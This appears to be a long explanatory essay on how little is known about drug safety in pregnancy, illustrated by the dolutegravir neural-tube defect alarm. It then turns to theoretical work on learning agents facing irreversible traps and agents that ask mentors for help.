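In July 1993 the FDA dropped the restriction, explaining that ethics boards, researchers and patients should have more say in whether a woman takes part (FDA, 1993). The change helped women who might become pregnant but not those who already were, because the new policy still aimed to prevent any exposure of a fetus. The policy recommends pregnancy tests and requires researchers to advise women on reliable contraception or abstinence during the trial (FDA, *Evaluation of Sex Differences in Clinical Investigations*, 2025).

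Bilinski and Emanuel, in *Fewer than 1% of United States clinical drug trials enroll pregnant participants* (2025), looked at drug trials from 2008 to 2023 that were open to women aged 18 to 45. They found that 0.8% had enrolled anyone who was pregnant. Some of the other trials had good reasons not to, since many drugs are already known to harm a fetus or treat diseases that are rare in pregnancy. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine* gives a better idea of how often the reasons are weak. Of 62 trials unrelated to COVID-19, 46 excluded pregnant patients. The reviewers judged the exclusion strongly justified in 17 of these, potentially justified in 15 and poorly justified in 14.

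### Twenty-seven years to a better answer

Adam, Polifka and Friedman (2011), in *Evolving knowledge of the teratogenicity of medications in human pregnancy*, measured how much doctors knew about the risk of birth defects from medications. They used TERIS, a database in which experts rate that risk for each drug. Of the 172 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010, the experts rated the risk of 168 (97.7%) as "undetermined". They had no human safety data for 126 of the drugs.

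Waiting did not help much. Adam and colleagues also checked 468 drugs approved between 1980 and 2000, and only 23 (5%) had moved by a full risk category or more in the last ten years. They estimated that a drug takes 27 years on average to go from "undetermined" to a more precise rating. That average may be too low, because if only 5% of ratings change in a decade, about 60% will still be the same after a century.

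A newer count uses a looser test, which is whether a drug's official label contains any human data on pregnancy. Byrne, Saucedo and Spong (2020), in *Evaluation of Drug Labels Following the 2015 Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule*, found such data for 31 (10.7%) of 290 drugs approved between 2010 and 2019. About 90% had animal data. A few of the 290 treat conditions that only men have, so the true gap is slightly smaller.

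### What a clean record can prove

Suppose n women take a drug at the relevant stage of pregnancy and none of their babies has a particular defect. If the true risk is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Finding no cases in 300 pregnancies rules out a risk above 1%, and ruling out a risk above 0.1% takes 3,000 pregnancies with no cases.

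The rule gives the best case. Neural-tube defects, in which the brain or spine doesn't form properly, affect about one baby in a thousand even if the mother takes no drug. Among 3,000 babies, about three will have one, and there is a 5% chance that none will. Researchers therefore have to compare exposed babies with unexposed ones. By the usual sample-size formula, they need about 1,050 pregnancies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 1%. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, they need about 23,500 in each group.

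The neural tube closes by the end of the sixth week of pregnancy, counted from the last period, when many women don't yet know they are pregnant. A drug started in the fifth month therefore can't cause a neural tube defect. A trial that enrols women who are already pregnant will usually miss the weeks when the risk is greatest, however many women join.

### Four defects in 426 births

Dolutegravir is an HIV drug that the FDA approved in 2013. It suppresses the virus better than the older drug efavirenz and has fewer side effects, and the virus is less likely to become resistant to it. Animal tests had shown no risk of birth defects. In 2016 Botswana became the first African country to make it the standard first treatment for all adults with HIV.

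Botswana was also counting birth defects, because a study in monkeys and a few case reports had earlier suggested that efavirenz caused neural-tube defects. Doctors had avoided the drug in women who might become pregnant. *Safety of Antiretroviral Exposure During Pregnancy* says that it took about ten years to gather enough data to rule out a link. The Tsepamo study began in 2014 to confirm that efavirenz was safe. Midwives at eight large government hospitals examined every baby, including stillborn ones, and photographed abnormalities if the mother agreed. A geneticist who didn't know which drugs the mother had taken reviewed the pictures.

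In spring 2018 the researchers noticed more neural-tube defects than expected among babies whose mothers had been taking dolutegravir when they conceived. *Neural-Tube Defects with Dolutegravir Treatment from the Time of Conception* (Zash, Makhema and Shapiro, 2018) reported 4 cases in 426 births (0.94%), compared with 14 in 11,300 (0.12%) among women who conceived on other HIV drugs. The researchers called this a potential early signal that needed more data.

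The same letter reported no neural-tube defects among 2,812 babies whose mothers had started dolutegravir during pregnancy. But half of these women had started in week 19 or later, and only 75 had started before the end of week six. Because timing matters, the 3/n rule should be applied to those 75 pregnancies rather than to all 2,812. It then rules out only a risk above 4%, instead of one above about 0.1%, so the absence of defects did not contradict the alarm.

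There was little data from outside Botswana to check the finding against. Zash, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Tube Defects and Antiretroviral Treatment Regimens in Botswana*, list eight other studies that together had 245 exposures at conception and no neural-tube defects. That rules out only a risk above 1.2%. An international registry had one defect among 247 exposures. The probability of exactly one is about 19% if the true rate is 0.1% and about 23% if it is 0.94%, so more than five years after approval, researchers could hardly tell from the registry whether the drug was harmless or raised the risk ninefold.

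Tsepamo continued and expanded to 18 hospitals. The table shows its results for babies whose mothers were taking dolutegravir at conception. The 2020 count comes from MDedge's *Neural tube defect risk from dolutegravir drops as clinical experience grows* (2020), and the last two updates come from Clayden's *Dolutegravir no longer linked to higher risk of neural tube defects* (2022).

| Data up to | Births | Neural-tube defects | Rate | 95% interval | Rate with other HIV drugs |
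|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 426 | 4 | 0.94% | 0.37–2.4% | 0.12% |
| March 2019 | 1,683 | 5 | 0.30% | 0.13–0.69% | 0.10% |
| April 2020 | 3,591 | 7 | 0.19% | 0.09–0.40% | 0.11% |
| March 2021 | 5,860 | 9 | 0.15% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.10% |
| March 2022 | 9,460 | 10 | 0.11% | 0.06–0.19% | 0.11% |

The rate seems to decline gradually mostly because each total includes the first four cases. Without the 426 births that caused the alarm, there were 6 defects in 9,034 births, or 0.07%, no higher than the rate with other drugs. Between May 2018 and March 2019, there was one defect in 1,257 births. If the true rate had been 0.94%, the researchers would have expected about 12.

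Nobody knows why the first group had so many defects. If the true rate was 0.1%, the chance of four or more in 426 births was about 1 in 1,000, but the researchers were watching several drugs and many kinds of defect, so a false alarm somewhere was much more likely. In *Neural Tube Defects and Major External Structural Abnormalities by Antiretroviral Treatment Regimen* (2023), Zash, Diseko and colleagues found no detectable increase in the full data, which covered more than 11,000 exposures at conception. The rate was 0.53% for babies conceived in 2017 and 0.09% afterwards. They suggest that the difference may have been due to chance, that dolutegravir may have interacted with something in the environment that year, such as a shortage of the vitamin folate, or that the first women to get the drug may have differed from later ones in some unmeasured way.

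*Strengthening the evidence*, a study in Eswatini, reports a neural tube defect rate of 0.08% among 4,902 women who took dolutegravir before conception, the same as among women without HIV, which makes a lasting effect unlikely.

### What the warnings cost

European and American regulators issued safety warnings about dolutegravir in May 2018, as aidsmap's *Dolutegravir* (2018) reported. Botswana soon advised women who wanted to become pregnant to avoid the drug. In July 2019, after the second set of results, the World Health Organization recommended that it be available to all women. Even so, Clayden wrote in 2022 that the original concern persisted in some places.

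The warnings were defensible given the evidence at the time. The first results suggested that if 1,000 women who were about to conceive avoided dolutegravir, about eight fewer babies would have a neural-tube defect. That estimate fell to two in 2019 and zero in 2022. Meanwhile, women who avoided the drug had to take a less effective one.

Bilinski, Emanuel and Ciaranello, in *Should Pregnant People Be in Clinical Trials?*, estimate that the delay in women's use of dolutegravir led to 3,228 deaths. They argue that an earlier trial would have prevented such harm while causing far less. This depends on whether the trial would have been large enough to change how regulators reacted. If a trial had already followed 300 women who conceived on dolutegravir and found no defects, adding them to the births of May 2018 would have lowered the estimated defect rate from 0.94% to 0.55%, which would still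 have been alarming. With 3,000 such women and three defects, the combined rate would have been 0.20%, and regulators might well have waited for more data.

A trial of that size would be hard to run. If one woman in ten becomes pregnant each year, researchers would have to follow 30,000 women for a year to observe 3,000 conceptions. But a trial of a few hundred could have ruled out a disaster on the scale of thalidomide before the drug went into wide use. It could also have randomly assigned women to dolutegravir or another drug, so that any excess would be less likely to come from differences between the first users and later ones.

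The warnings could also have cut off the data needed to correct them. If every woman with HIV had stopped taking dolutegravir before conceiving, the record would have stayed at four defects in 426 births, apart from pregnancies already under way. Instead, the number of deliveries among women who had conceived on the drug kept rising after May 2018. Some trials applied the caution strictly. *AntiRetroviral Therapy In Second-line* describes one that required contraception because of the alarm and withdrew any woman who became pregnant, although researchers continued to follow her outside the trial.

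### The case for keeping pregnant women out

The strongest reason for excluding pregnant women from drug trials is that the fetus bears a risk it can't agree to. Parents make medical decisions for children who can't consent, but usually for the child's own benefit, and a first trial of a new drug offers none. The harm may be permanent, and an early sign of trouble in one pregnancy comes too late to protect that child.

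Companies also worry about lawsuits. Janice Bush of the Janssen Research Foundation told an FDA workshop in the 1990s that trial participants had rarely made substantial claims, but that in many US states a child harmed by a parent's decision can sue after reaching adulthood. A company may therefore have to wait about two decades to learn whether it is liable. Legal trouble led to the withdrawal of Bendectin, a medicine for pregnant women, despite good evidence that it was safe, according to *Perception of drug teratogenicity among general practitioners and specialists in obstetrics/gynecology*.

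Supporters of including pregnant women in trials reply that excluding them shifts the risk to women who take the drug outside a trial. Suppose 10,000 pregnant women a year will take a new drug regardless of its label, and it raises the rate of a serious defect from 0.1% to 1%. Each year, 90 more babies would have the defect until someone noticed. A trial with 1,050 women in each group would cause about nine extra cases and have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Women in the trial would also know that the drug's safety was uncertain, and doctors would monitor them.

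The case for including pregnant women in a trial is weaker if they would not otherwise take the drug. If an older medicine with a long safety record works nearly as well, doctors can prescribe that instead, and the trial's nine cases would be avoidable harm. Exclusion therefore makes most sense for first trials in healthy volunteers and for drugs with good alternatives, and least sense for drugs that treat diseases such as HIV, epilepsy or severe asthma, which women can't safely leave untreated during pregnancy.

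*Excluding pregnant and nursing people from clinical trials causes more harm* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2025) reports on a study by Bilinski, Emanuel and Ciaranello, which concluded that systematically including pregnant participants would bring health benefits that far outweigh the expected harm. Part of the benefit comes from showing that some drugs are safe, because women who fear harm to the baby may otherwise cut their dose or stop a treatment they need. Burrow, Hinton and Clarke (2025), in *Do pregnant people have opportunities to participate in clinical trials?*, accept that exclusion sometimes protects the individual while harming pregnant people as a group. A woman has no duty to accept the individual risk of joining a trial for the sake of the group, so she should be free to refuse, but this doesn't justify making the decision for her.

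### Animals, registries and late trials

Without trials at conception, doctors rely on other evidence, starting with animal studies, which can mislead in both directions. The monkey study made efavirenz look dangerous when it was not. Standard tests found nothing wrong with dolutegravir, but after the alarm, *Dolutegravir in pregnant mice is associated with increased rates of fetal defects* reported more defects at doses equivalent to those used in people but not at higher ones, a pattern that is hard to explain. By then the human data were becoming more reassuring.

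Registries collect reports on women who take a drug during pregnancy. The woman or her doctor should report the pregnancy before knowing how it ends, because later reports can exaggerate the rate of defects. If the true rate of a defect is 0.1%, and doctors report half of the affected births afterwards but only 1% of the normal ones, the defect will appear in almost 5% of the reports. Registries that enrol women in advance avoid this problem but grow slowly, and only 40 of the 290 drugs that Byrne and colleagues examined had one.

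A registry may also miss the women at risk. *Current perspectives on paediatric HIV management* notes that 75% of the data in the international HIV registry came from the United States and Canada, and 7% from Africa. American food companies add folic acid to grain products to help prevent neural-tube defects, but Botswana had no such programme. If dolutegravir is harmful only when folate is low, even a very large American registry might not show the harm.

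Tsepamo avoided the main weaknesses of registries because it recorded nearly every birth at its hospitals, regardless of which drugs the mother had taken or whether the baby was healthy. But midwives could see only defects on the surface of the body, so the study missed most heart defects, and it did not cover pregnancies lost before 24 weeks. *Dolutegravir developmental toxicity is mitigated by magnesium and folate in zebrafish embryos* reports that an American study of insurance claims found no increase in neural-tube defects with dolutegravir but more pregnancy loss. Later data from Eswatini did not link the drug to pregnancy loss, so its effect on pregnancy loss is less settled than its effect on neural-tube defects.

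Trials that start later in pregnancy avoid the weeks when organs form. They can't show whether a drug is safe at conception, but they can show whether it works and what dose to give. A woman's body changes so much during pregnancy that the usual dose may be too low. *We don't know what we don't study* warns that without such studies, doctors may give women too little of a drug or none, which can harm mother and baby.

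### The draft international guideline

Regulators have begun to move away from excluding pregnant women from trials by default. In 2023 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, set up a group to write the E21 guideline. The ICH endorsed the draft, *Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials*, in May 2025. RAPS (2025) says the aim is a worldwide framework for "including and retaining" pregnant and breastfeeding people in trials. Retaining them helps researchers learn about the early weeks of pregnancy. If a woman conceives during a trial and stays on the drug, her pregnancy provides information about conception that a trial of women who are already pregnant can't.

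E21 is still a draft. The European regulator, the EMA, took comments until September 2025 and has since published them, and the final version will probably not appear before early 2028, according to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*. Each country's regulator then has to adopt it. Bilinski and colleagues want a binding requirement to plan for pregnancy research, like the one American law already imposes for research in children.

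For now, most new information will come from pregnant women who take medicines outside trials. In 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on how to study drugs in pregnancy after approval. According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), the guidance recommends comparing pregnant women who take a drug with pregnant women who have the same disease but don't take it. *Towards improving the safety of medication use in pregnancy* (Jardine and de Bruijn, 2026) argues that observational studies may be the quickest way to close the information gap, because including pregnant people in trials remains complicated.

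For dolutegravir, this approach produced a fairly clear answer about nine years after approval and four years after the alarm. In the meantime, women with HIV went without a better treatment, and some of them died. The answer came from thousands of women who conceived while taking the drug in a country that was already examining newborns for another reason. Most medicines have no such study, so doctors can learn little about their effects in pregnancy even after pregnant women have taken them for decades.

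## An agent that cannot undo its mistakes

A learner may miss something good forever if it avoids questions that are dangerous to answer, but trying to answer every question may lead it to do something it can't undo.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with the "heaven or hell" problem. An agent, meaning a learner that acts in an environment over time, must choose between two unlabelled actions. One leads to a high reward in every later round, say 1, and the other to a low reward, say 0. Neither choice can be undone. The agent has no information about which action is better, so by the two-worlds argument it has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in one of the two possible arrangements. Over a million rounds, this loses about 500,000 in reward on average.

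Testing an action cautiously does not help, because the first trial is also the final choice and no backup controller can bring the agent back from hell. If an action leads to hell, a lottery that takes it with a probability of 1% has a 1% chance of leaving the agent there for good.

Suppose the agent can also stay where it is, for a reward of 0.6 a round. Guessing earns 0.5 a round on average, so the agent should stay. Staying gives it no information about the two actions, so it never learns which one leads to heaven, where it would earn 0.4 a round more.

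### Optimal from inside a trap

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) formalises a natural goal for an agent, which is to eventually do as well as possible in whatever environment it meets. The value of a strategy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that receiving the highest possible reward for ever has a value of 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the value of its strategy approaches that of the best strategy. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the difference, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes for ever, as long as they become rare.

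The definition compares strategies from the agent's present position, however it got there. An agent in a trap therefore counts as optimal, because no strategy does better from inside the trap. Lattimore and Hutter point this out themselves and think it is unavoidable in environments with traps. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that meets the definition even though it destroys itself on the first step and gets a reward of 0 from then on.

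Ordinary regret is stricter, because it compares the agent with what was possible at the start.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Cohen and colleagues found an agent, Inq, that is, because it chooses at random when to explore. This lets it explore less and less often without stopping permanently, as in the randomised dose-finding design of Azriel and colleagues. Inq also explores more when it expects to learn more.

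### Why such an agent tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 it will eventually either be destroyed or reach a point where it can no longer be destroyed.

The theorem needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the agent's true environment has a value that approaches 1. A value approaching 1 would mean nearly the highest reward forever. The assumption still allows the highest reward to occur infinitely often. Without some such assumption, an agent that had reached this "heaven" could safely stop exploring.

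Suppose the agent can always press a certain button, and each press has a 1% chance of destroying it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent presses the button only a limited number of times, say three, and survives.
2. Imagine a second environment that is the same except that a fourth press brings the highest reward for ever. This environment is computable too, so the agent's guarantee covers it.
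3. The agent never presses a fourth time, so by the two-worlds argument it behaves in the same way in both environments.
4. In the second environment, pressing the button always has a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. It therefore never approaches the best value, which contradicts the guarantee.
5. The agent must therefore keep pressing the button for as long as it exists. Its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 presses and 0.7% after 500, and it approaches zero.

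The same reasoning covers any sequence of actions that the agent could start from a recognisable, recurring situation. The theorem therefore applies to every kind of event, good or bad. Either the event happens, or the agent eventually has no more recurring opportunities to cause it. Cohen and colleagues don't have to define destruction, because the result holds for any definition.

They call an agent "incapacitated" if it no longer has any such opportunity to destroy itself. For a person or an autopilot, this would mean losing much ordinary ability, since even a pen can be dangerous. But a chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing, so the word doesn't suit every agent. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which may continue to have opportunities to destroy themselves, but in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

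### Infinite time and far-fetched worlds

The theorem does not establish when the agent will be destroyed. Suppose a simple learner presses the button with probability 1/t in round t, starting in round 2. If 1% of presses are fatal, it has about an 87% chance of surviving a million rounds and a 50% chance of surviving 10³⁰ rounds, which would take far longer than the age of the universe at a billion rounds a second. If every press is fatal, its chance of surviving even the first 100 rounds is 1%. An asymptotically optimal agent may have to explore more than this learner does, but its risk within any real lifetime still depends on how often it explores and how deadly the trials are.

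The class of environments is also extremely wide. The proof relies on a world in which a fourth press of the button brings endless reward, although nothing in the agent's experience suggests this. As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought flying was unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

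An agent that weighs such possibilities by their probability can decline to explore. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It may stop exploring, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example with two options. The first always gives a reward of 0.5 per round. The second gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. At the start, the agent assigns a 25% probability to the second option already giving 1, and a 50% probability to it never doing so. Each round's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's.

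Testing the second option once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never testing it. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the option will never give a reward. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops testing and will never find out if the option starts giving rewards in round 200. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop when further exploration isn't worth the risk.

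Most research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps. Either the agent can get from any state to any other, or someone regularly returns it to the start, so every mistake is temporary. Other work assumes that the agent knows in advance which actions are dangerous, or knows a safe policy. An engineer with a good simulator or a well-understood machine may be able to justify one of these assumptions.

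Cohen and colleagues chose such a wide class because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which does not consist of a few fully visible states that keep recurring. They argue that if the difficulty arose only in simple models, it could be expected to disappear as AI improves, as self-driving car crashes might. They also distinguish assuming that mistakes are reversible from making ordinary simplifications. A method that assumes the wrong kind of random noise often does only slightly worse in practice, whereas an agent that assumes it can recover from anything may do something fatal.

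This is a good reason to distrust learning methods that ignore traps. It doesn't show that advanced agents in general will destroy themselves, because nobody has to build an agent that is optimal in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter had already suggested looking for a weaker goal, since the world isn't usually designed to defeat the agent and people mostly care about how it behaves in the fairly near future.

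### An agent that lets a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose one such weaker goal, doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, starts with a range of possible environments and policies that the mentor might follow. In each round it estimates how much it would learn about both by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Inq uses a similar formula, but takes the informative actions itself.

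Mentee has two proven properties if its concern for the future doesn't keep extending further ahead as time passes. The probability that it hands control to the mentor approaches zero, and the value of its strategy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept handing over control at some fixed rate, it would have to expect to learn a fixed amount again and again, and the total would exceed that initial uncertainty.

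The experiment placed Mentee in a grid of 100 cells with walls, traps and dispensers that paid a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. An agent that entered a trap got −30 in every later round, so each of those rounds cancelled the average reward from 40 rounds at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in 6.7% of rounds.

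The other agents had no help, so the comparison shows how much Mentee gained from the mentor's knowledge. Mentee did better than the mentor because it could head for a dispenser once it had found one.

The guarantee is narrower than the experiment might suggest, because it covers only Mentee's exploration, and only if the mentor is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it may misjudge an unfamiliar action and destroy itself. The second result also compares Mentee with a mentor starting from Mentee's current position, so a trapped Mentee still matches the mentor, who would be stuck there too.

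### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure an agent's chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A low average risk isn't enough, because an agent with a one-in-a-thousand risk per round has only about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds.

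The agent should also need less help over time, but in general it cannot do this and still reliably avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on some problems, even though the mentor never would.

In the construction, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many sections. Knowing the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and on average half of its guesses are wrong. With one natural choice of scale, a wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all million rounds is still less than 1 in 50,000.

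The problem becomes solvable under two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor follows a policy from a known family simple enough to learn from examples, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance". The second is that an action the mentor takes in one situation would be nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. For example, a doctor might reasonably treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray much like a 3.1 mm one.

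The agent then works as follows:

1. It predicts the mentor's action, giving more weight to policies that agree with the mentor's earlier answers.
2. If the mentor has already taken that action in a similar situation, the agent takes it too.
3. Otherwise it asks.
4. It also asks at random now and then, to improve its predictions.

The predictions limit the number of mistakes, and each mistake adds little risk because the agent acts alone only in familiar situations. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the planned number of rounds grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question.

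The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also seek rewards and may fall into traps. It measures regret against a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that ends up in hell doesn't erase its mistake by acting as well as possible there. If the mentor would have gone to heaven, that agent's regret is T − 1 over T rounds. An agent can solve the heaven or hell problem by asking one question of a mentor who knows which action leads to heaven.

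Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, but often only slightly. If a situation is described by n numbers, both grow roughly like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 32,000 when n is 1 and 530,000 when n is 10. An agent in a complicated world would therefore need help for a very long time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that records collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

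The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. If the agent mistakes a new danger for something familiar, it acts without asking. Recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is an open problem, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Declining a bet without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has nobody to ask but can abstain. In each round it sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward that is always 0, or commits, which means following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

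While the agent abstains, it sees the situation and its own reward of 0, but not the reward it would have received by committing. Abstaining produces no evidence about a risky bet, so the agent can't decline the bet until it has enough. It has to gather that evidence by committing in situations where a mistake would be tolerable.

The agent knows that committing pays off in one central, familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most a known amount per unit of distance from there. The algorithm uses this as follows:

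1. It always abstains if the distance from the centre is more than about the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is 14 for a million rounds.
2. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and commits in each cell at first.
3. If the results show with high confidence that committing does harm in some cell, it abstains there from then on.

If the reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single commitment within the region can lose only about 14. The algorithm is cautious only in how it chooses the region. Inside the region, it allows an action until the data show harm, which is the reverse of the notification company's per-step rule.

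Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution of this kind is necessary. If extreme situations are common enough, an agent that commits in the first round regardless of what it sees can have infinite expected regret. But caution is not always enough. If every situation is very far from the centre, committing may earn 1 in every round or lose a huge amount at once, and the agent can't tell which. Then, as in the heaven or hell problem, every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to time on at least one problem.

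In simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, a single number described each situation. In one test, the reward for committing was 1 at the centre and fell by 1 for each unit of distance from it. When extreme situations were fairly common, a standard bandit algorithm suffered very large losses, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. When extreme situations were rare, the standard algorithm also did well.

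In another test, committing gave a reward of 1 in every situation, so caution had no benefit. With the more extreme of the two distributions, the algorithm never commits in about 5% of situations. Over 500,000 rounds it would miss about 24,000 in reward without learning that those situations were harmless.

The model contains large losses but no traps. Any single loss becomes small compared with the total if the agent goes on for long enough, which isn't true of a trap like hell.

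### Where the mentor's knowledge comes from

Someone has to know which actions are safe before an agent can find out by asking. In the grid experiment, the programmers gave the mentor a map of the traps. A surgeon who supervises a surgical robot has learned from teachers and earlier patients, some of whom were harmed by operations that surgeons now avoid. Asking the surgeon lets the robot avoid those operations without repeating the trials that showed they were harmful.

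A mentor can protect an agent from a danger the mentor doesn't understand. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out some complicated and deadly sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, and might not recognise it as deadly. An agent that leaves exploration to the person avoids it too. A mentor who only vetoed actions that looked dangerous might allow it.

If a mentor avoids a harmless and valuable action out of mistaken fear, an agent that copies the mentor will avoid it too, and neither will ever get the benefit. The measure of regret that Plaut and colleagues use does not count this loss. An agent can sometimes do better than its mentor, however. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved in 2019 that, under certain assumptions, an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

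Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to a parent. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes cause injuries the child can recover from, such as a broken arm rather than a broken neck. The child learns from these accidents which unknown things are too dangerous to try later. Plaut and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from bad experiences that aren't catastrophic, as someone who has had food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their present model doesn't include this kind of learning, which would work only for dangers that cause milder harm first.
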